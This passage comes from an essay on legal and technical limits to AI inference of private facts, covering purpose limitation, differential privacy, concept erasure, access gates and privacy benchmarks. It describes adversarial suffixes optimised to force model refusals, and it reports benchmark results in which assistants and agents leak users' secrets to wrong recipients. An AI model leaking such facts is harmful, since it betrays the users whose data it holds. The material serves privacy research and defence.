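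The law's gaps differ from the EU's. It doesn't protect people acting as employees, whom Article 5(1)(f) protects, and its list of sensitive inferences omits political opinions. Colorado's attorney general began enforcement in 2023 by sending companies letters about sensitive data and opt-outs, but no well-known penalty for a sensitive data inference has followed.

### Giving the model a purpose

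A ban only works for inferences that lawmakers thought to name. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose a rule that would not depend on a list of banned inferences. Their paper first circulated in January 2024, while the AI Act was still a draft.

They imagine a research group at a public university hospital that wants to diagnose psychiatric illness from people's voices. Patients volunteer recordings and medical records, and the group trains a model that can predict depression or anxiety disorders. It anonymises the records and trains the model so that the parameters contain nothing about any patient. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so the purpose the patients agreed to no longer binds anyone. An insurer can then get hold of the results in two ways.

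1. The group sells or gives the insurer the model, and the insurer runs it on calls to its telephone hotline.
2. The group shares the anonymised records, and the insurer trains a model of its own. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that the UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

The GDPR applies again once the insurer assesses a particular caller, but by then it offers little help. The insurer can ask for consent and deny a policy to a caller who refuses. It may also build the model into a larger risk calculation, so that the predicted illness raises the premium without appearing in a file. The caller also can't rely on the original purpose, which was promised only to the patients.

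The size of the loophole depends on whether the model is anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took the view that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators must check case by case. Language models that can reproduce parts of their training text may well fail the check. A small voice classifier may pass if it was trained with techniques that hide individual contributions, and the loophole would then remain open for the hospital's model.

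#### The proposed duties

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would let people train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trained a model on an existing dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them.

1. Look back, find out why the data exist, and make sure that the new model's purpose fits.
2. Look ahead, before training, to everything the model could do in other hands, including uses the developer doesn't intend.
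3. Register the model and its purpose in a public database if any of those possible uses is high-risk.
4. Wait for the regulator's decision before publishing a registered model for anyone to download. The regulator could insist on "hosted access" instead, where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and decides whose requests to answer.

The main argument for attaching a rule to the model is that it gives its holder power over people outside the training data. A model trained on patients' recordings to detect depression can be used on anyone whose voice is available, so the patients' decision to take part in a study affects millions of people who had no say in it. Limits on each person's own records don't help, for the same reason they don't help against imputation, but a limit on the model would. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier add that patients will stop volunteering if they learn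 what their recordings are used for, so the rule would help medical research in the long run.

They also mention screening job applicants for medical conditions, a second misuse that makes the two approaches easier to compare. The European Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace and treats detecting depression there as banned. Its guidelines also state that identifying whether someone is sick isn't emotion recognition, which an employer could use to contest the ban. An employer that ran the hospital's voice model on applicants would probably already break Article 5(1)(f), while an insurer that ran it on callers would not. Purpose limitation for models would stop both, along with uses nobody has thought of yet.

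A purpose limit on models would not stop a company that collected voice samples from the start to judge applicants' mental health. The training data and the model would share that purpose, so the company would satisfy the limits on both. Only a ban, or the GDPR's requirement that the purpose be legitimate, could stop it. Purpose limits and bans each cover cases the other misses, so there is a decent case for having both.

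The proposal is also unclear about how strict the limit should be. Its formal definition allows only the original purposes, which would be stricter than the GDPR. Elsewhere, the paper allows new purposes that are "compatible" with the old one, even though Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the GDPR's compatibility criteria as insubstantial and object that companies apply them to themselves. Their proposal would at least add a regulator and a public register, but much would still depend on how broadly the developer worded the purpose. Their own example of a stated purpose is "medical care". A suicide-prevention helpline could reasonably claim to fit it, but so could an insurer that called its risk scores a mental health programme.

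### A model with no single purpose

The hospital's model does one thing, so its purpose is easy to state. A general-purpose model can draft emails, check contracts, write code and discuss symptoms, and its developer doesn't know which of these a given customer wants. A single purpose covering all these uses would have to be something like "processing language", which rules out nothing, and a rule requiring a narrow purpose would prevent the developer from building the model.

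A second problem is that people wrote the training data for other purposes. The Reddit user who complained about getting stuck at a hook turn was venting about Melbourne traffic. If a developer had to prove the original purpose of every comment, article and recipe it collected, and use each one only for that purpose, nobody could train a large language model on the web. Some people would welcome that, but they should argue for it as a ban on such models.

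Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier recognise that general-purpose models are the hard case. They criticise the AI Act for using computing power to decide which models pose a systemic risk, and for exempting many models that anyone can download. They propose registering large models, assessing unintended uses and preferring hosted access. These measures would give regulators a much better view of who is doing what with the models, but they wouldn't give the models the specific purpose that purpose limitation requires.

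I think a more serious problem is that the proposal only stops specialised models from carrying knowledge from one setting to another. A general-purpose model doesn't need the hospital's recordings to guess from someone's writing that they are depressed, because it was trained on a great deal of text about depression. The insurer could paste a caller's emails into an ordinary assistant and ask whether the caller seems depressed.

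#### The British regulator's answer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, accepts that one model can have many uses and asks developers to divide the work into stages. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation text, treats collecting data from the web, developing a model, and developing an application on top of it as separate purposes. The developer must define each purpose in enough detail that the developer, the people in the training data, the people whose data the finished application will process, and the ICO can all understand it. The ICO kept this position in its December 2024 response to the consultation.

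A developer that states its purpose only as developing a generative AI model will have trouble showing why it needs particular kinds of personal data. The ICO acknowledges that purposes are harder to specify early on, and asks developers at that stage to consider which functions the model will have and what kinds of products it could lead to. CNIL takes much the same position, as described in the first section.

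This works well for narrow products. A company that builds a tool for answering customers' emails can state that purpose precisely, and estimating which customers are depressed plainly isn't part of it. But one of the regulator's example applications is general-purpose and can be used for any of the tasks the regulator lists. Alice's assistant is also general-purpose, and at the last stage its purpose is about as broad as the model's was.

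Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, divide the process more finely, treating training, validation and application as legally distinct stages, each of which may change the purpose. They doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose. They write about sales, where companies rarely collect customer data to train models. A shop that takes an address to deliver a parcel and later uses it to train a recommender system has changed the purpose, even though the address is the same.

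Dividing a long technical process into finer stages makes it harder to hide a change of purpose, but the stages don't all matter equally to the people concerned. Validation checks how well a model works on data that wasn't used to train it, and need not lead to any conclusion about a particular customer. The CJEU took a similarly relaxed view of testing in the Digi case, where copying customers' data to check for errors was compatible with running the service. People start to be assessed when the company moves from training the model to applying it.

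Developers also like to reuse a dataset for the next model. The ICO expects them to consider whether this is compatible with the reason for collecting the data, and above all what the people in it could reasonably have expected when the processing began. This is easier for a company that deals with those people directly. For other companies, the ICO suggests publicity campaigns and prominent privacy notices, along with safeguards such as anonymisation. Publicity is a weak safeguard for people whose words are already in the dataset, because a later campaign can't change what they expected at the time. On Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's argument, the anonymisation that protects these people also removes the limit on purpose.

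#### What developers forbid

Companies that run general-purpose models limit by contract what the models may be used for. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and from classifying individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including by inferring sensitive attributes. Anthropic's 2025 policy prohibits emotion recognition, with similar exceptions, and biometric categorisation by race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. Many of these restrictions closely follow Article 5 of the AI Act.

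OpenAI's rule on emotions goes further than the EU ban in one way, because it isn't confined to biometric data. A manager who pastes the team's emails into ChatGPT and asks who is unhappy would break OpenAI's terms, but not the EU ban as the European Commission interprets it. OpenAI's may be the only such rule that clearly covers inferences from text at work.

Developers already host these models themselves, so they can watch for violations and close accounts. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to help with code for a tool to monitor social media posts. A large operation like that leaves traces, but one manager's question about a few emails looks much like any other request for a summary. To find it, the developer would have to analyse everyone's chats.

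Limits on use are harder still to enforce for models that people can download. Meta's licence terms for its Llama models prohibit inferring health, demographic or other sensitive information about individuals without the rights and consents that the law requires. This is quite close to what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want for open models, a stated limit that stays attached to the model and binds whoever uses it next. But Meta cannot see what a company does with a copy on the company's own computers.

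A developer can also change its policy at any time without asking the people the policy protects, who are usually not parties to the contract. The policies bind only customers, so Alice's provider could forbid her hospital to infer anything about her health and still keep its own note that she is often ill.

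## Can anyone guarantee that a fact will not be inferred?

People can break a ban or a contract, so Alice might prefer a technical guarantee that no model can work out her illness. Nobody can give her one as long as she wants useful help from an assistant and researchers publish useful findings about illness.

### What hiding a clue achieves

Suppose 2% of an assistant's users have a certain kidney disease, and the provider wants to know which ones. Among users with the disease, 20% ask for low-potassium recipes and 50% ask for help fitting work around regular hospital appointments. Among other users, the figures are 1% and 10%. A user with the disease is therefore 20 times as likely as another user to ask for the recipes and 5 times as likely to ask for the scheduling help.

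These clues are easiest to combine as odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. This gives the same answer as the earlier formula for a flagged person. The odds of the disease start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and each clue multiplies them by some factor.

1. Omar, an invented user, asks for low-potassium recipes. The odds become 20 to 49, which is a probability of 20/69, or about 29%.
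2. He also asks about appointments. The odds become 100 to 49, which is a probability of 100/149, or about 67%.

The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent among people with the disease and among people without it. In each group, those who ask about recipes must be just as likely as the rest to ask about appointments.

If Omar hides one of the questions, so that the provider can't tell whether he asked it, its multiplier no longer applies. Hiding the appointments question lowers the probability from 67% to 29%, and hiding the recipe question lowers it to 9%. Hiding both takes it back to 2%, but no lower, because the provider still knows how common the disease is.

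This works only if no proxy remains. Suppose three quarters of the people who ask for low-potassium recipes also ask how to boil potassium out of potatoes, and that 1% of other people ask this, whether or not they are ill. A user with the disease is then about 9 times as likely as another user to ask how to boil potassium out of potatoes.

| What the provider knows Omar asked about | Probability that he has the disease |
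|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 2% |
| Appointments | 9% |
| Potatoes | 16% |
| Recipes | 29% |
| Appointments and potatoes | 48% |
| Appointments and recipes | 67% |

Omar hid the most revealing question, but the provider still estimates about a 50% chance that he is ill. A proxy of this kind can't be stronger evidence than the clue it stands in for, but a year of chats may contain dozens of proxies, and Omar would have to recognise them all to hide them. If the provider can see that he deleted something, the deletion may also be a clue.

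Making a model forget a fact has the same limits as hiding it. In an example from *UIPE* (2025), a paper on making language models forget, a developer makes a model forget that a patient called John has diabetes, but the model still knows that he needs regular insulin injections. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a real case in which a model seemed, after unlearning, to have lost the fact that an architecture firm had created a building in Toronto. But the model still knew which property company the firm was known for working with, and that this company owned the building. Another model could infer the lost fact from those two facts.

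Real conversations contain plenty of proxies. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers removed every explicit self-disclosure from people's chat histories, then had a language model guess each person's country, gender and age. Its F1 scores (1 is perfect) were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. For country and gender, the model typically settled on the right answer from just the first 5% of a person's messages, the smallest share tested. The researchers attribute the results partly to markers left in the text and partly to the model's stereotypes.

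Models don't always guess correctly, though. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the model Kimi was somewhat better at guessing users' gender than a program that always gave the most common answer, but much worse at guessing their education. Omar may well keep his secret, but he can't count on it.

### Totals that give people away

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models. A census office wants to publish totals and averages without revealing any one person's answers. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) calls the difficulty of doing this "the inference problem" and gives the example of an engineering department with one female professor. If the university publishes the total salary of the department's professors and the total for the men, anyone can find her salary by subtraction.

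A database that refuses questions about very small groups can still reveal a fact about one person, as *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows. Its example is an imaginary college database of 12 employees that answers questions only about groups of two to ten people. Somebody who knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science wants to learn her salary. The database won't give the total for female computer science professors, because that group has only one member. So the person asks for the total salary of all the women, which is $90,000, and the total for all the women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. Both groups are large enough, and the difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

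The method works even if the questioner knows little about the person. Denning and colleagues found that in almost any database, a questioner can use one well-chosen group, such as "men", to work out the answer to every forbidden question. They concluded that statistical databases are "almost always subject to compromise", and that refusing many more questions would make a database useless without making it safe.

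By 1983 Denning and Schlorer were more hopeful. They described ways to add noise to the answers, such as randomly rounding each count up or down to a multiple of five, and thought that noise and some simple refusals would be secure enough for many purposes. They judged each method by its security, the resources it required and how much information it destroyed, and found that no method did well on all three.

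### Why useful statistics can always give someone away

Dodd's colleague needed little more than the database's own answers. It is harder to protect against inferences that draw on what people already know from elsewhere. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict standard under which access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that a useful database can't meet this standard in general.

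In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone hears that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little on its own, but anyone who looks up the average in the database learns her exact height, even if the database contains no record of her.

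The proof turns this example into a general method.

1. If a database is useful, it tells people something they could not have guessed, such as an average.
2. Someone who knows the data can use that answer as a secret key to encrypt a sensitive fact about a person.
3. The encrypted message looks like random characters to anyone without the key, so it is harmless alone.
4. Anyone who gets the answer from the database can decrypt the message and read the sensitive fact.

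Adding noise to a database's answers doesn't prevent this. A fact can still be inferred if each user gets a slightly different answer, as long as the answers are close enough to the truth to be useful. Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", since only a database whose output is empty or random would be safe.

Nobody is likely to encrypt Terry Gross's height using Lithuanian averages, and Dwork and Naor call their own adversary "arguably contrived". They proved that no method can rule out every harmful combination of statistics and outside information, which is much weaker than proving that every statistic is dangerous. They didn't want people to give up on limiting disclosure.

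With language models, the outside knowledge is less contrived. A model has probably already learned rough average heights and many other facts about groups and places, so an innocent remark may be enough for it to infer a private fact. The Reddit user who mentioned a hook turn made such a remark, and the model had already learned where drivers make those turns. Withholding all the general knowledge that allows such inferences would be impractical, because the same knowledge makes the model useful.

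### What differential privacy promises

Dwork and Naor recommend a relative standard called differential privacy, which they credit to Dwork and the computer scientist Frank McSherry, in place of an absolute one like Dalenius's. It compares what happens if a person's record is in the data with what happens if it isn't. A procedure *K* that turns data into a published result is ε-differentially private if

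Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

for every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person's record, and for every set *S* of possible results. The procedure has to include some randomness, usually noise that it adds to the answer, and the probabilities are over that randomness. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the promise is. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so no result can become more than about 10.5% likelier because one person joined the dataset.

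Suppose an insurer consults the published results before deciding whether to cover someone, and would have a 20% chance of rejecting her if her record were left out. If her record is included and ε is 0.1, that chance is at most about 22%. This limit holds whatever else the insurer knows, including any encrypted messages, which is why Dwork and Naor's proof does not rule out this guarantee.

The promise weakens as a study includes more of the people who share a trait. For a group of *c* people, the factor becomes e^(ε*c*). With 100 people and an ε of 0.1, the factor is more than 22,000, so the definition puts almost no limit on what the results may reveal about the group as a whole. Dwork and Naor intended this, because the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups.

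Privacy loss also adds up when the same people appear in several studies. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) writes that overly accurate answers to too many questions will eventually destroy privacy. She calls the choice of ε, which limits the privacy loss, "a social question", so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

In Dwork's best-known example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. They would have gone up even if she had refused to take part, since the insurer needs only the finding and the fact that she smokes. Differential privacy protects her from harm caused by her own record in the study, but not from harm caused by a true conclusion. Dwork doesn't regard this as a defect, because Mary also learned from the finding that smoking causes cancer and joined a programme to help her quit.

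The provider that wanted to know about Omar's kidneys would still get a probability of about 67% if it took all its multipliers from a differentially private study. For the same reason, differential privacy does not close the loophole that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe, since an insurer could still run the hospital's voice model on its callers.

Differential privacy also can't protect Alice from her own assistant, because it works for questions about groups of people and she is asking about herself. Suppose one dataset contains only her message and another is empty. To satisfy the inequality with a small ε, the assistant would have to be about as likely to produce the same email whether or not she had written to it, which would make the email useless to her.

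### Models that learn more than their task

Another approach would be to control what a model learns, so that a model trained for one purpose contains nothing useful for another. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) tests whether this is possible. In the paper, "overlearning" means that a model trained on a simple task also learns to recognise sensitive characteristics that the task doesn't involve.

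Song and Shmatikov studied models trained, for example, to tell whether a face is male or female. Such a model first turns a photo into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and then uses these numbers to give its answer. They trained a second model to predict race from the numbers alone. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race, although gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the photos. Race could be predicted almost as well, with 61 to 62% accuracy, from the numbers produced by a gender model trained only on faces of one race. The developers of such a model could not have trained it to ignore other races, because its training data included none.

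Song and Shmatikov then tried to remove the sensitive information by "censoring", or training the model to do its task while making it hard for a second model to predict the characteristic from its representation. The results varied a lot from task to task.

| Task | Sensitive characteristic | Task accuracy before and after censoring | Accuracy on the characteristic before and after | Guessing the most common answer |
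|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 90.4%, 90.2% | 62.2%, 53.3% | 42.5% |
| Indoor or outdoor photo | Exact type of scene | 91.4%, 90.8% | 31.0%, 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Age of a tweet's writer | Who the writer is | 76.2%, 58.0% | 38.5%, 34.3% | 6.9% |
| Identity from a photo of a head | Whether two heads were in the same photo | 77.3%, 52.0% | 88.0%, 70.0% | 68.5% |

In the last two cases, censoring badly damaged the model's performance on its main task, and with the tweets it hardly hid the writer's identity. In the first two, it lowered accuracy on the main task by less than one percentage point, but the characteristic could still be predicted better than by guessing. Another censoring method worked better on the scene photos, cutting accuracy on the type of scene to 2.3% while lowering accuracy on the main task by 1.6 points. So Song and Shmatikov's conclusion that censoring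 can't suppress such information is a little too strong for their results. But they also found a way to undo some of the censoring, which raised accuracy on race from 53% back to 59%.

They also concluded that learning itself can't be a regulated purpose under the GDPR, because nobody can work out everything a model has learned, and so nobody can disclose it or ask for consent to it. They showed that a small amount of new data was often enough to adapt a model to another task, even without the original training data. This is a problem for purpose limits on models, because a developer who registers the purpose of a gender classifier and promises to keep to it still can't promise that the model contains nothing about race.

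#### Newer models and newer methods

Speech models also overlearn. According to *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a simple classifier could read a speaker's sex or gender from the internals of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, with an F1 score of 0.94 (chance 0.50). Scores were 0.70 for accent (chance 0.19) and 0.40 for age group (chance 0.20). Transcribing speech doesn't require knowing any of these, although recognising an accent may well help.

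Methods of removing such information, now usually called concept erasure, have improved a good deal since 2019. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested older methods on small language models and found that even the best left gender or race predictable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method brought this close to chance. It did less damage to the main task in more capable models, and in one of these, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the damage was mild when the method used information about the main task. Akbari and colleagues infer that the damage may come from how a particular model mixes the erased attribute with information needed for the task, and not necessarily from a link between the two in the world. This is some evidence against Song and Shmatikov's suspicion that overlearning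 is unavoidable for some tasks.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, improved on this. They removed gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, until a classifier could guess it only 56% of the time, roughly chance. Another classifier could still identify the person's profession, out of 28, from these representations 74% of the time. With the method of Akbari and colleagues, profession accuracy at the same level of erasure was 56 to 61%.

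Simai and colleagues also prove that their method can work perfectly under certain conditions. One is that the information it keeps must be independent of the information it removes, which they acknowledge is idealised. The problem in the potato question also arises inside a model, because professions are not independent of gender. Most nurses are women, so a representation that records that somebody is a nurse also gives a clue to their gender, and no method can remove that clue and keep the profession intact.

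*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) puts a limit on what can survive. If *X* is the original representation, *A* the characteristic to remove and *Z* the representation after perfect erasure, then

I(*Z*; *X*) ≤ H(*X* | *A*)

The left side is how much *Z* reveals about *X*. The right side is how much about *X* remains uncertain when *A* is known. The more a person's gender reveals about their biography, the less of the biography can in principle survive when gender is erased. A function that outputs random numbers erases every characteristic perfectly but keeps nothing, like Dwork and Naor's safe but useless database.

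Even perfectly erasing a fact from a model would not guarantee that no one could infer it, because the text itself may contain clues. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues reported that they could read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the internals of a Llama chat model with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, which suggested that the model forms a picture of its user. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a simple program that counted words and short runs of letters, without any language model, scored 0.92 to 0.98 on the same test. The high scores therefore don't show that the model forms such a picture, though it may. The program's scores also suggest that erasing the user's age from the model would achieve little, since anyone with the transcript could infer it from the wording. The conversations were role-played, and the clues in real ones are probably fainter.

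### Limits on who infers, from what and for which use

Restrictions can still make an inference much less certain, even if they can't guarantee that nobody will make it. The provider reached 67% for Omar only because it had seen both of his questions. An advertiser that has seen neither has learned nothing from them, so it matters who receives his messages. If he asks about recipes in one company's app and appointments in another's, one company can reach 29% and the other 9%, and a rule against pooling the data stops either from reaching 67%. How far such rules lower the probability depends on which proxies remain, so a regulator can't promise a particular figure.

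Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, argue that when companies analyse whole populations of users, the consequences are hard to assess at the outset, because rich data allow inferences about individuals that are not explicitly in the data. They still defend purpose limitation and the rule that organisations should collect no more data than they need. They cite evidence that in many systems each addition of data improves the results less than the one before, so companies could often collect much less with little loss.

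A limit on use doesn't depend on probabilities. If the law forbids insurers to charge smokers more, Mary is protected whether her insurer learned that she smokes from her shopping, from a model or from the smell of her coat. Song and Shmatikov similarly recommend that regulators concentrate on how people apply models and accept that the models may still recognise sensitive characteristics. Biega and Finck mention the wider view that the law should focus on use instead of collection, now that people generate data everywhere they go.

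Omar's case is a reason to keep both kinds of limit. A regulator has to notice a forbidden use before acting on it, and may not be able to tell from an insurance premium based on a hundred factors that one of them was a guess about his kidneys. An insurer that never received his messages can't use them, even if nobody is checking.

Replacing an absolute promise with a relative one is useful outside statistics too. Alice's provider can't promise that nobody will work out that she is ill, because Dan may guess it from her absences. But it can promise that her messages will play no part in anyone's decisions about her job or insurance, and keep that promise whatever Dan guesses.

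## How well do technical controls on inference work?

Engineers can try to limit what an AI system infers about someone by changing the text before a model reads it, restricting which records the model receives, training the model, or blocking certain answers. Each approach has had some success, but most of the tests check only whether a system reveals something it shouldn't, so they would miss an inference that a model uses without mentioning it.

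### Rewriting the text

People can make inference harder by removing clues from what they post. Ordinary masking tools, which blank out details such as names and places, do little to prevent it. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4 still guessed 56% of the writers' attributes correctly after Microsoft's Azure service masked a set of invented online comments. They propose a more targeted method called TRACE.

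1. An open language model reads the text along with a question about the writer, such as their income. TRACE lists the words that carried most weight in the model's processing.
2. A second model guesses the answer and explains, step by step, which phrases led to it.
3. The second model rewrites the text to break that chain of reasoning, changing as little as possible.
4. TRACE repeats the process until the guess becomes unsure, the text stops changing, or five rounds have passed.

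On the invented comments, TRACE cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68% to 24%. An earlier rewriting method by Staab and colleagues did about as well, cutting both models' accuracy to 26%. TRACE had a clearer advantage on real Reddit comments, where it cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 30%, while the earlier method cut it to 41%.

The results depend on the attribute. When the attacker was a small Llama 2 model, TRACE reduced its accuracy from 74% to 7% on location but only from 51% to 41% on income. Accuracy on gender fell from 79% to 53%, which is close to a coin toss, and no rewriting could do much better. Yan and colleagues nevertheless treat the gender result as a weakness, because the attacker still gets an answer.

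Rewriting a text to hide personal details also removes some of its meaning. A language model that graded the rewritten texts for meaning, readability and invented content gave them 87 out of 100 when GPT-4o did the rewriting, and 81 when the older GPT-3.5 did it. Individual texts can still lose important details. In one example, a man in Montreal reminisces about his teenage craze for James Bond films. TRACE turns him into "a person in a city" who liked some famous movies, and the attacking model then guesses that the writer is a woman. The rewrite misleads the model, but it is too vague to post in a Bond forum.

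The second half of the defence adds a string of characters to the writer's text without changing the text itself. A program makes up to 10,000 random changes to the string, looking for a version that makes a model begin its reply with "I" and continue with a word such as "cannot". This requires access to the model's word probabilities, so it works only with open models. Combined with TRACE, it reduced the accuracy of the open models' inferences to below 5%, and often to zero. An attacker who guessed at random whenever a model refused would still be right about 13 to 16% of the time.

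An attacker can weaken this defense by having another model clean up odd-looking text first. The added string alone cut a Llama 3.1 model's success rate from 57% to 0%, but the rate recovered to 34% when GPT-4o cleaned the text. Public comments also stay online for years, and their writers can't tune the string against models that haven't been released yet.

Rewriting is less suited to conversations with an assistant. Alice has to say that she is off sick, or the email makes no sense. If a model run by OpenAI rewrites her message, OpenAI also receives the original, so anyone hiding something from a provider would have to rewrite it on their own device. Hiding a writer's traits may not hide their identity either, since the earlier test of anonymised prompts found that rewriting barely affected whether a provider could tell who wrote the prompts.

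### Controlling which records the model sees

Many assistants search a user's or employer's files before they answer. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), the search step brought up documents containing secrets 62.8% of the time, and those secrets stayed private only if the model left them out of its answer. Assistants given no explicit privacy instructions disclosed secrets in 15.8% of the conversations designed to draw them out.

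Purpose-based access control applies purpose limitation when data is requested. Each record carries a label listing the purposes it may serve, each request declares its purpose, and ordinary software compares the two before releasing anything. If Alice's message is labelled "drafting correspondence", the software refuses a request whose declared purpose is advertising.

The labels are the weak point because people have to write them. The police in Hesse and Hamburg did not label their data by origin even though the law required it. A requester can also declare a false purpose. Notes that the system infers need labels too. A cautious rule would allow a note to be used only for the purposes that all its sources share, but a note drawn from fifty messages with different purposes might then have no permitted use.

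#### Privacy Conductor

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this general type, based on contextual integrity. Its premise is that a language model should never decide who may see a document, because the model's judgment is unreliable and can change with the wording of a request. Instead, an accountable person or body writes the policy, and a gate between the assistant and the documents applies it mechanically.

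Each document has a label that lists its sensitivity level and the roles that may receive it, such as doctor or billing specialist. For most documents about an individual, the requester must also have an assigned relationship with that person. A nurse can therefore open her own patients' records but not those of every patient in the hospital. The gate blocks anything the policy does not clearly allow, and it never reads the text of the request, so clever phrasing can't widen access.

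Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on 105 invented documents, mostly from a clinic, and 24 invented people, making 2,520 pairs of person and document. The policy allowed 259 pairs and forbade the rest, and the gate got every one right. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the software follows its policy. In a more interesting experiment, language models wrote the labels.

| Model writing the labels | Correct sensitivity level | Correct list of roles | Forbidden requests allowed | Legitimate requests refused |
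|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 |

The models were fairly good at describing a document and much worse at deciding who should get it. With GPT-5.4's labels, the gate refused more than a third of the legitimate requests. When each model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. A majority vote over the five attempts did not reliably help.

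One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, but that can't explain why a model's own labels are inconsistent. Thornton and colleagues also gave the models 214 cases based on court rulings under American health privacy law. The most accurate model allowed 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures. The researchers suggest that models could draft the descriptive parts of labels while people decide on access.

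Privacy Conductor uses roles and relationships as proxies for purpose. A doctor assigned to Alice can open her file to treat her or to find out whether she would make a reliable babysitter. The gate doesn't check the text of requests, so it can't distinguish between these purposes. Requiring a declared purpose would help if someone checked it.

The gate also does little about inference. Each label has a field for facts that a document implies without stating, but the gate doesn't use this field, and it judges each document separately. Suppose a manager may see Alice's shift swaps, her travel claims and her requests for early finishes. The gate would release all three, and the assistant could make inferences from them together. The gate does guarantee that the assistant can't quote or draw on a document it never received, which is stronger protection than any control inside a model can provide.

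### Teaching models what to withhold

Researchers have built several tests, mostly based on contextual integrity, of what a model passes on once it has the information.

#### What the tests measure

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* introduced ConfAIde, one of the first benchmarks to test whether models can reason about what is appropriate to share when they receive information from several sources and write something for other people. Most of it consists of questions, but it also includes a small set of meetings for the model to summarise. GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time.

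Models' answers to questions about privacy proved a poor guide to their behaviour in one study. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 493 scenarios based on privacy laws, research and suggestions from the public. Each specifies the five parameters of contextual integrity, and a simulated assistant then carries out a task up to its last step. In one, John asks for help with an email to his manager, and his calendar shows lunch with a recruiter. The model under test writes the email, and another model checks whether a reader could infer the sensitive fact from it. GPT-4 did well when asked whether sharing such facts was acceptable. But even with an instruction to protect privacy, it leaked them in 26% of the scenarios, and Llama 3 70B did so in 39%.

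Both tests usually involve one secret at a time. A long-term assistant stores hundreds of facts about its user, most of them fine to share with somebody. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses ten fictional people with an average of 147 facts each and about 45 tasks, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. A fact may be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. The "violation" score is the share of facts that a model reveals in at least one task where they don't belong, across five attempts at each task. The "completeness" score is the share of necessary facts that the model includes.

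GPT-5 had a leak rate of 25% and included 57% of the information needed. GPT-4o leaked less (15%) but included only 44%, while Qwen-3 32B leaked 69%. Leaks accumulated with use, and GPT-5 went from leaking 0.1% of a person's facts after one task to 9.6% after 40, attempting each task once. Models often identified the relevant subject but shared too much about it. For example, GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office 82% of the financial details it needed, along with 14% of those it didn't.

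These scores depend on who decides what is appropriate. In CIMemories, GPT-5 decided by playing people with strong, moderate and weak privacy concerns, and Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the judgments on which all three personas agreed. This leaves out the contested cases, where a norm would be most useful. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many labels are missing from the published data, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

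#### Scores for 2026 models

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in October. The agents worked on 936 tasks across simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and eight other services. For example, an agent asked to update a hiring manager about a candidate might come across the candidate's background check while looking for the details. The table gives the share of tasks in which an agent passed at least one protected fact to someone who should not have had it.

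| Model and the software running it | One attempt | At least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
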